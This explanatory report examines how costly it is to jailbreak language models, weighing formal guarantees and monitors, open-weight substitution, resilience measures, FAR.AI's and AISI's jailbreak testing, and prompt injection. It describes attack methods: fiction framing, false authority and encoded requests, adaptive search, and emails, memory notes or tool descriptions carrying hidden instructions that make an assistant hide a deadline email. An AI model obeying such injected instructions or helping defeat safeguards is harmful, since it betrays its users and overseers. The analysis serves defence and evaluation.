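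Anthropic made a similar objection in a June statement quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). It argued that recalling a model whenever one narrow jailbreak is found would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Vassilev largely accepts the point about cost. He notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt, and he expects updates to make their work harder. In NIST's announcement he recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates and preparation to limit the damage when an exploit occurs. He wants finding new exploits to cost more than attackers can spend. In practice the engineers want much the same thing, though he stresses that the work will never end.

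The comparison with ciphers also shows the weakness of this reply. Decades of failed attacks give cryptographers good reason to think that nothing much better than guessing will break a good cipher, but nobody has a similar reason to rule out better attacks on language models. Measurements of the effort an attack takes therefore cover only the methods that testers know. Attackers can also share the effort of finding an exploit because, as Vassilev points out, one found in one company's system is usually soon used against others with the same weakness.

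### Research that seeks guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input the proof covers. Turing's result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Amer and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that covers about 8,700 lines of code. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons.

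Large language models are hard to safeguard completely, partly because they have billions of parameters. Another obstacle is that nobody has specified harmful help with chemistry as precisely as engineers can specify a safe manoeuvre with distances and speeds.

For agents, a guarantee is possible at the point where they act. Amer and colleagues prove that if a developer can list the harmful actions, and a monitor sees every action and can stop it, then the monitor can block exactly those actions. This holds for a model of any size, even if an attacker has taken over the agent. Such a monitor could prevent every payment to an unapproved account, for example, but it would not prevent harm from the contents of files the agent is allowed to write.

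Other researchers seek a numerical bound on how often a system fails. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers an agent that takes H steps per task. To keep the expected share of unsafe tasks below δ, the developer sets the monitor's threshold so that it misses a violation with probability at most δ/H at each step. For 50-step tasks and a target of 1%, the limit is 0.02% per step. Setting the threshold with the standard form of the method would then take about 5,000 recorded violations, even if the monitor caught every one.

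The proof assumes that violations during deployment are statistically interchangeable with those the developer used to set the threshold. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by searching for different kinds of violations. The monitor can also change the behavior it measures, because a blocked agent may try something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that a detector's record on runs where it blocked nothing therefore does not determine how well it will do once it starts blocking.

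Safety guarantees are also difficult to combine. *CAGE* (2026) shows that certifying each of an agent's inputs separately does not certify them jointly. Suppose an agent may pay up to $100 from one type of account and up to $90 from another, and it sees an $88 bill for the first type. If only the amount is wrong, and the true figure is up to $5 higher, the payment is still within the $100 limit. If only the account type is wrong, $88 is still within the $90 limit. If both are wrong, the agent could pay $93 from an account with a $90 limit.

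A guarantee may also apply least often to the kinds of input attackers use most. In tests for *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), one certificate was valid whenever its condition held, but the condition held for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs.

Some researchers hope to build systems that are safe by design. Hasan suggests that a system attach to each output a proof of compliance that a simple program could check. This avoids judging every possible output in advance, but again requires a policy precise enough for proofs. Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could also monitor AI agents. Ball and colleagues object that a monitor as capable as the agent would make the untrusted agent unnecessary, while a weaker one could miss harmful prompts.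 They prove that such failures are possible for some models, but not that this design would have them.

To limit the pessimistic argument, researchers would need a definition of harm that a program can check, and a bound on that harm that still holds when attackers choose the inputs and split a project across many requests. Alternatively, they could try to prove that any successful attack takes some minimum effort. Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, detecting a harmful prompt is as hard as breaking a cryptographic puzzle. Defenders need a proof that finding a jailbreak is that hard.

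## The view that society must prepare for safeguards to fail

Even if a developer proved that nobody could jailbreak its model, the proof would cover only that model. An attacker refused by one company's model can try a rival's with weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model and run it without any company monitoring its use. People who stress resilience expect dangerous capabilities to spread this way whatever any one developer does. They value safeguards mainly as a way to gain time, and they want society to use that time to prepare.

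### Switching to another model

An attacker who can choose between models can use the one with the lowest cost per success (c/p) among those capable enough for the job. Once one such model helps everyone who asks, better safeguards on the others no longer raise the attacker's cost.

Some open-weight models already help almost everyone who asks about hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Safeguards also hardly hindered the tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. Firmer refusals would not have helped much,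 since people who have the weights can often train a model to stop refusing.

Switching from a closed model can also save money. A run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the newer GLM-5.3, from August, nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered to vetted partners. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in Google Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, and chance could easily explain the difference.

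Many people who download a large model cannot run it, however. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one recommended setup needs 64 or more AI chips. A well-funded group can rent that much hardware, but a lone attacker would more likely use a hosting service, which could monitor its customers, or a smaller model. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year, according to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

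### How far open models trail

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, uses a general index of ability to calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He uses one version of the index so that he can compare scores from different years, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. For each open-weight model, he finds an earlier publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between the two releases.

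On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when it was released. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so figures from release days understate the usual lag.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The table also includes Epoch AI's earlier estimate for general ability, and results from AISI and from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.

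| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

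Open models may be worse at hacking than at other work, which would fit Epoch AI's two figures. But CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, so the subject of the test cannot fully explain why the estimates differ. The best open model also changed between the two main estimates, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about three weeks after Epoch AI published its cyber figure.

The lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI measured a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on short tasks that each test particular skills. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the lag was almost seven months. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. But real break-ins are probably more like the long attack, so the short tasks may make open models look more dangerous than they are.

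The lag in cybersecurity seems to be shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

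A defender's time to prepare also depends on when it gains access. Raschka compares open models only with publicly available closed models. A company with access before the public release has longer to prepare, and one that must wait for the open model has no head start.

### The fourth pillar of the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus added resilience to its three older pillars of risk assessment, development, and control of systems in use, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Open-weight models were a large part of the reason, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The Consensus also warned that some developers were about to release open models as capable in biology as closed models whose makers could no longer rule out a high risk of misuse.

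The new pillar covers research on tracking how AI spreads, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for agents, such as a way to identify which agent took an action. The goal is to help society resist, absorb, and recover from harm. The contributors present resilience as a complement to safeguards.

In a simple model of the value of delay, a safeguard holds back a capability for L months, and misuse causes harm h in each month that attackers have it. The delay prevents L × h of harm even if nobody prepares. If defenders use the delay to cut the harm in each of the following T months by a share r, they prevent a further r × T × h. With a six-month delay and a 20% cut lasting three years, the delay prevents 6h and the preparation prevents 0.2 × 36 × h = 7.2h.

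Delaying steady harms such as fraud is worthwhile even if society does not use the time to prepare, because six months without them is a gain in itself. But if someone would cause a catastrophe as soon as they had the means, delay does little more than change the date unless society uses the time to prepare.

### Patching software before attackers have equal tools

Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had helped find. Some of the flaws Mozilla found with AI were very old, including a 20-year-old one described in its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

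Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 31 in April 2025 to 423 in April 2026, according to *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026). But in one set of 271 flaws, only three warranted their own entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, so the raw count probably overstates the gain in security.

Mozilla argues that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively". Attackers have long had the advantage because they need only one flaw and could spend months of expert work looking for it. If AI can cheaply find every flaw that a human expert can, defenders can use it to find those flaws before attackers do.

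Tests later in the year were less encouraging. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the details of a Firefox version and access to the public code changes made since that version's release. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build and cost about $1,000. Once a victim opened a web page, the attack could read files on their computer.

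The attacks combined an unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 rediscovered each time, with flaws that Mozilla had fixed in public code but not yet in users' browsers. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159.0. Even after hundreds of fixes in the spring, Firefox still had flaws that a downloadable model could find in the autumn. The same method failed against Chrome despite about $100,000 of effort, though a better model might succeed.

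A published patch helps attackers work out what flaw it fixes. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and eight from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The model took 31 minutes to produce its first demonstration of a Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Organisations take much longer to install patches, because they often test them first and may have to take systems offline.

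Patches are more useful if they are released while only defenders have the best models, because attackers then have weaker tools to use against users who are slow to update. Once open models have caught up, attackers may need only a day or two to exploit a flaw after its patch is released.

Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla is changing how it releases fixes. A serious attack on Firefox may need one flaw to take over the process that handles a web page and another to escape from that process. Mozilla plans to stagger some fixes so that there are fewer times when flaws of both kinds are visible but unpatched.

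### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs physical material as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This screening does not depend on which AI model the customer used, so switching to an open model does not get around it. The Singapore Consensus lists global screening of DNA orders among its research priorities.

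A customer can evade DNA screening by switching suppliers. If 90% of suppliers screened perfectly, an attacker who picked one at random would fail 90% of the time, but one who looked for a supplier that did not screen would never fail at this step. Screening therefore does little against a careful attacker until almost every supplier takes part, unlike a software patch, which protects whoever installs it. Governments could use a delay to bring in the remaining suppliers, and screening companies could use it to improve how they recognise newly designed sequences.

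Defenders may also have more time to prepare for biological attacks than for software attacks. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports the argument that the practical barriers to making a biological weapon are far higher than those to attacking software. If so, an open model that matches a closed one at answering biology questions does not immediately give its users the same ability to cause harm.

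### Objections to relying on resilience

Strict safeguards can deny defenders the tools they need to prepare. When attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, it tried to use closed models for help, @IT reports. Their safeguards blocked its requests, so Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's GLM models to defend itself. A closed model's safeguards can delay defence as much as attack for defenders without trusted access, such as volunteers who maintain a small piece of widely used software.

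The Singapore Consensus acknowledges large gaps in putting resilience measures into practice, and says that attackers can get around most methods of tracking AI use. Resilience measures are also harder to test than safeguards, because a society can't rehearse its response to a pandemic as often as Anthropic's testers could attack a classifier, which was 198,000 times.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is acute for resilience measures because some of the disasters they are meant for have never happened. Patching is easier to defend because it also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

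Another worry is that developers will spend less on safeguards if they expect others to deal with the damage. Safeguards use computing power and annoy customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who never use the product. A developer could also use the substitution argument as an excuse not to guard a capability that will be public in six months. Under the model of delay, society benefits from guarding it for those six months, but the developer may gain little. That is a reason to pair resilience with rules that make developers pay for some of the damage when safeguards fail. So far, the worry is based more on reasoning about incentives than on documented cases.

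### Evidence that a delay reduced harm

The number of bugs Mozilla fixed does not measure how many attacks it prevented, because attackers might never have found or used most of them. Researchers could get a better measure by waiting until an open-weight model matches the model defenders had early access to, then running it on both the current software and the version from before that early access. Flaws that the open-weight model can exploit only in the old version are the ones defenders fixed in time. Researchers would also need to know how many users had installed the fixes by then.

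Some of those fixes would have happened anyway, so the test also needs similar software whose makers had no early access. Partners tend to be larger and better staffed, so comparing them with everyone else would mislead. A company with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them at random. Suppose 100 projects got early access and 100 did not, and attackers later broke into 10 of the first group and 20 of the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. If break-ins were rarer, the trial would need many more projects.

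Authorised testers could check DNA screening by placing mock orders at the start and end of a delay. They should focus on the suppliers least likely to screen, because a careful attacker would do the same.

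## How much it costs to jailbreak a current model

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems for weaknesses, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading closed models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimates were about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they put the cost for those two above $14,200.

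AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of their testing, often within hours.

### FAR.AI's catalogue of attacks

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 attack components, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three contain the harmful request, for example inside a piece of fiction, and 21 add material around the request, such as a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the request's form by encoding or translating it, and the remaining 6 are follow-up messages. The team rewrote most of the published attacks because companies quickly block the exact wording of well-known ones.

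The components combine into more than 100 million valid attacks. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each domain, it first tried a combination on eight harmful requests and kept it if it worked on at least half. It then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, it tried those that passed both rounds on all 72 requests for the domain and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

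On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (6.3%) and 385 of the expert's 500 (77%) were universal in at least one domain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (1.8%) and 231 of the expert's (46%) were. Someone with that much experience would need to try only one or two combinations on Grok, and two or three on Gemini, to find one that works. The expert mostly found the same weak points as the random search, but faster. Neither approach found anything on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

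FAR.AI has turned the catalogue into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds reliably gets dangerous help from it. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fail it. A model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use and have described publicly.

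The team found no universal biology jailbreak for the newer models. This is encouraging because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, but the automatic graders may have caused the team to miss some. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that the graders had missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. If that rate held generally, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average, too low to count as universal. The graders did pass ten biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, so it was possible to pass despite these errors.

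### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 found for Grok may be variations on a single trick. An appendix to the study therefore gives a more careful estimate for each domain.

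The estimate assumes an attacker who tries the combinations in random order. The attacker first tests each one on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Each remaining combination is tested on a total of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first that works on at least 75% of them. With 103 requests, a combination with a true success rate of 85% passes a strict statistical test about 80% of the time, while one at exactly 75% passes only about 5% of the time.

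The expected cost is then

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one request, and s is the average chance that a combination passes the screen. N is the number of combinations in the test. W is the sum of their estimated chances of passing both stages, so N / W is the average number of combinations the attacker has to try.

R corrects for near-duplicates. For two equally good jailbreaks, R is 1 if they share no components, 1.5 if half of the components used in either appear in both, and 2 if they are identical.

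Suppose a request costs 2 cents, 20% of combinations survive the screen, W is 50 out of 1,000, and R is 1.5. The attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 requests per combination and tries 20 combinations, so the total cost is $0.02 × 27 × 20 × 1.5, or about $16.

The study's estimates are higher than that:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
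| Chemical | $102 | $307 | None found |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | None found |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | None found |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | None found |

Most of these figures depend heavily on the screen. Without it, a chemical jailbreak for Grok would cost $719 instead of $102. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

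The formula includes the price of requests but not the cost of building the tools, which FAR.AI already had, or of replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI sent each model about 60,000 harmful requests in the first stage alone, and an ordinary customer who did that might lose the account early on. But an attacker who copies a working jailbreak from someone else pays almost nothing.

### What no successes in 1,000 tries can show

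If a share q of all combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − q)^1000. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%. So after 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in 1,000 are universal jailbreaks, a result known as the rule of three.

Many jailbreaks could still exist. With more than 100 million valid combinations, a share of 0.3% would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks, though the result is also consistent with there being none.

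The expert's 500 failures are stronger evidence than 500 random failures would be. On Grok, the expert's combinations worked about 12 times as often as random ones. If expertise helped as much on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 500 expert failures would be equivalent to about 6,000 random ones. Nobody knows whether it does, because the expert may have learned tricks that those two companies have already blocked.

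Timm and colleagues estimate a cost from zero successes by setting W to 3 instead of 0, so their hypothetical attacker tries about 333 combinations on average. They conclude with 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. That conclusion is too strong because the formula gives an average cost, not a minimum. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. The bound also applies only to attackers who draw combinations at random from FAR.AI's catalogue.

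The same $14,200 appears for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, even though the companies charge different prices. It is also the same with and without the screen. It therefore seems to be a common cap on what the test could detect, rather than a measurement of any one model. The study shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to break with known tricks than Grok and Gemini, but it can't show how much harder.

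### Hours of expert work

AISI usually reports how long its experts take to break a model, but that time hardly mattered in its early tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports results from May 2024 in which four leading models gave harmful answers in 90–100% of cases when testers tried the same basic attack five times.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies compared two later models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement but said every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable.

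In 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the attack because the version it received had a configuration problem.

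OpenAI reports that AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 allowed long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. They also did not seem to weaken the model's performance on public hacking tests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

The expert time needed for a jailbreak therefore rose from ten minutes to seven hours, and then seems to have stopped rising. The figures probably aren't comparable, though, so this may not mean that safeguards have stopped improving. Davies found that a single model could take about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The time also ranged from 30 minutes to five hours across different companies' latest models. His team kept developing more sophisticated attacks, so a model that takes them six hours to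 break in 2026 may be much stronger than one that took them seven hours a year earlier.

The time a jailbreak takes also depends on luck. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour, a single success after six hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours, so the difference between six and seven hours is meaningless. The earlier jump is more convincing, because the times for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 42 or more only about one time in 20.

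Davies attributes the gains to companies' spending on safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan AI. FAR.AI's results also fit this explanation, since random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on its predecessor. This evidence favours the engineers, because it means that a company can make its models more robust by spending on safeguards.

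### Why FAR.AI and AISI got different results

Both groups tested GPT-5.5, so it gives the clearest comparison. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak, but AISI found one after six hours.

FAR.AI used static attacks and deliberately left out adaptive ones, which can work better against strong safeguards but need a separate search against each live system. Feedback from failed attempts can greatly shorten that search. On a combination lock with five dials of ten digits, someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try 100,000 combinations, while someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 50. Language models rarely give such clear feedback, but even a partial clue about why an attempt failed can save an attacker a great deal of work.

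AISI also had much more information than an ordinary attacker, who sees little more than a refusal. In the GPT-5.6 tests, its staff could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and each classifier's verdict in real time. In earlier tests of biology safeguards, OpenAI also gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed. The private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found that such access doesn't guarantee success.

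Skill is harder to separate from the other two factors. FAR.AI's red-teamer was experienced too, but had to write all 500 attacks without seeing how any model responded. Knowing which published tricks usually work was enough to break Grok and Gemini. Breaking the better-protected models seems to take someone who can invent an attack and keep revising it. Davies's team had been practising for two years.

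The two sets of results are compatible because FAR.AI measured how well a model resists someone who combines known tricks, while AISI measured how well it resists skilled insiders. Most criminals fall between these two kinds of attacker, and nobody has measured how much a jailbreak would cost them.

AISI's figures still suggest that $14,200 is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would spend. At an assumed $200 an hour, ten hours of expert work costs $2,000. An attacker without AISI's inside knowledge might take ten times as long, at a cost of $20,000. A ransomware gang or a government could easily afford that. On present evidence, jailbreaking the best-protected models has become too expensive for casual attackers, but engineers have yet to show that it is too expensive for well-funded ones.

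### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a single bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, although there was no agreed way to judge how useful the bypass was to an attacker. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that testers including the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

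The order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days after the models' release and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Amazon researchers had found the bypass. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that Amazon first shared the finding with Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed it with US officials. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

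Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no help that other models would not have given without a jailbreak.

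Anthropic also says the bypass reached only requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless. If so, the cost of finding the bypass is weak evidence of how much a dangerous jailbreak would cost.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

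### Newer models

Robustness does not always improve from one release to the next. In OpenAI's tests against adaptive attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer safeguards did about as well as GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra did better. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at first resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by adjusting what the model refuses.

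SecureBio, an outside tester, found a related problem before the launch. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its biology classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and by 6 November it had an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers compensated for a failure in the model's own training. However, the requests came from a benchmark, and a jailbreak might have defeated both the classifiers and the model's trained refusals.

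A jailbreak of a more capable model is also worth more. AISI tested OpenAI's models, without the cyber guardrails in the public versions, on a simulated company network. It had expected that no model released in 2026 would be able to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, so even a perfect jailbreak of it would not have got an attacker into this network. For the engineers' strategy to work, the cost of a jailbreak has to rise at least as fast as the value of what it unlocks.

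FAR.AI's July prices may already be out of date. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the $278 figure is for an older model. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 is as robust as its predecessor but gives no price for jailbreaking it. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release.

### How to tell whether defence is gaining

Testers could separate progress in defence from progress in attack by keeping unchanged copies of old systems, including their safeguards, and running old and new attack methods against old and new systems. Suppose the attack methods of 2026 break a 2026 system in six hours and a 2027 system in 60, while the methods of 2027 break the 2027 system in six. Defence and attack would both have improved tenfold, but testers who compared only each year's attacks with that year's systems would measure six hours both times and see no change.

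Estimates of what a jailbreak costs should give the number of requests as well as the dollar amount, because the dollar amount also depends on the model's price. Infobae reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra for developers, so a jailbreak search that used the same number of tokens would cost 20% less even if the two models were equally robust.

Researchers also need to know how much AISI's inside view helps it jailbreak a model. They could randomly assign equally skilled teams to two groups. One would see the classifiers' verdicts, as AISI does, and the other would have only a customer's account, with bans switched on. The organisers would count the hours, requests and accounts that each team used. They should include the teams that gave up, because averaging only the successful teams would make the system look weaker than it is. With enough teams, the results could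 be used to roughly estimate how long a criminal would need from how long AISI took.

OpenAI already reports part of the data needed to measure how much a jailbreak costs. For GPT-6 Astra, it plots how often the model withstands all n attacks as n grows. But it tested the model alone, without the classifiers that a real attacker would face. The same curve for the complete system would be more useful.

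After a company fixes a jailbreak, the team that found it should try to find a variation. If finding one takes ten minutes, the fix probably blocked little more than one form of the attack, but if it takes as long as the first search, the fix probably removed a whole class of attacks. This test is important because AISI expected to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported for GPT-5.6.

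Automated search helps both attackers and developers, and researchers could estimate who benefits more by comparing the results of two independent searches. Suppose a developer's program finds 40 distinct jailbreaks, an outside program finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The developer has found half of the outsiders' jailbreaks, so it has probably found about half of all jailbreaks, which suggests a total of about 80. Together the two programs have found 50, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because jailbreaks that are hard for one program to find tend to be hard for the other.

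Repeating this with each new generation of search programs would show whether developers are finding a growing share of the jailbreaks that outsiders can find. The outside program should have only a customer's access, and the testers should record how many accounts it loses. Automated search is helping defenders more if the developer's share rises towards 100% and outsiders need more requests and accounts to find each remaining jailbreak. It is helping attackers more if cheaper search lets outsiders keep finding jailbreaks the developer missed, at a steady or falling cost.

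## Instructions hidden in the material that agents read

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the user has asked an agent to read. The user is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

The attack is possible because a language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. The developer's instructions usually come first, followed by the user's request and then the output of the agent's tools, such as the text of an email. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing outside the model enforces this priority, so the model may follow a sentence in an email that reads like an instruction.

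Databases had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless programs pasted that text into their own commands. Programmers fixed this by sending the command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never runs the contents. Leading language models instead interpret emails and instructions by the same process. An email's text also has to influence the model somewhat, because an assistant that ignored the text could not tell whether the email was urgent.

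### One email, from arrival to action

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the assistant fetches the inbox, this instruction enters the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. If the model takes it for a legitimate order, it uses its email tool to mark the deadline email as read and then summarises the rest. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

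A filter for dangerous content would probably find nothing wrong here. Assistants mark emails as read all the time, and the action is harmful only because the user didn't want it. The assistant's log of tool calls would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are usually too long and complex for people to check.

If the assistant has long-term memory, a hidden instruction can take effect much later. Suppose the marketing email contains an instruction to remember that messages from a certain supplier are never urgent. The assistant saves this as a note, which remains even if the user deletes the email. When the supplier writes about a deadline weeks later, the assistant leaves the message out because the note now looks like the user's own preference.

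An instruction hidden in an installed tool can also take effect later. Agents choose between tools by reading descriptions that the tools' makers supply, so an instruction hidden in a description may do nothing until the user asks for a task that needs that tool. The maker might also add the instruction after the user has approved the tool. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes this gap between insertion and activation as a recurring property of such attacks. This delay makes the attacks harder to study, because a test that ends with the session would record the email about the supplier as a failed attack.

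### Two public competitions

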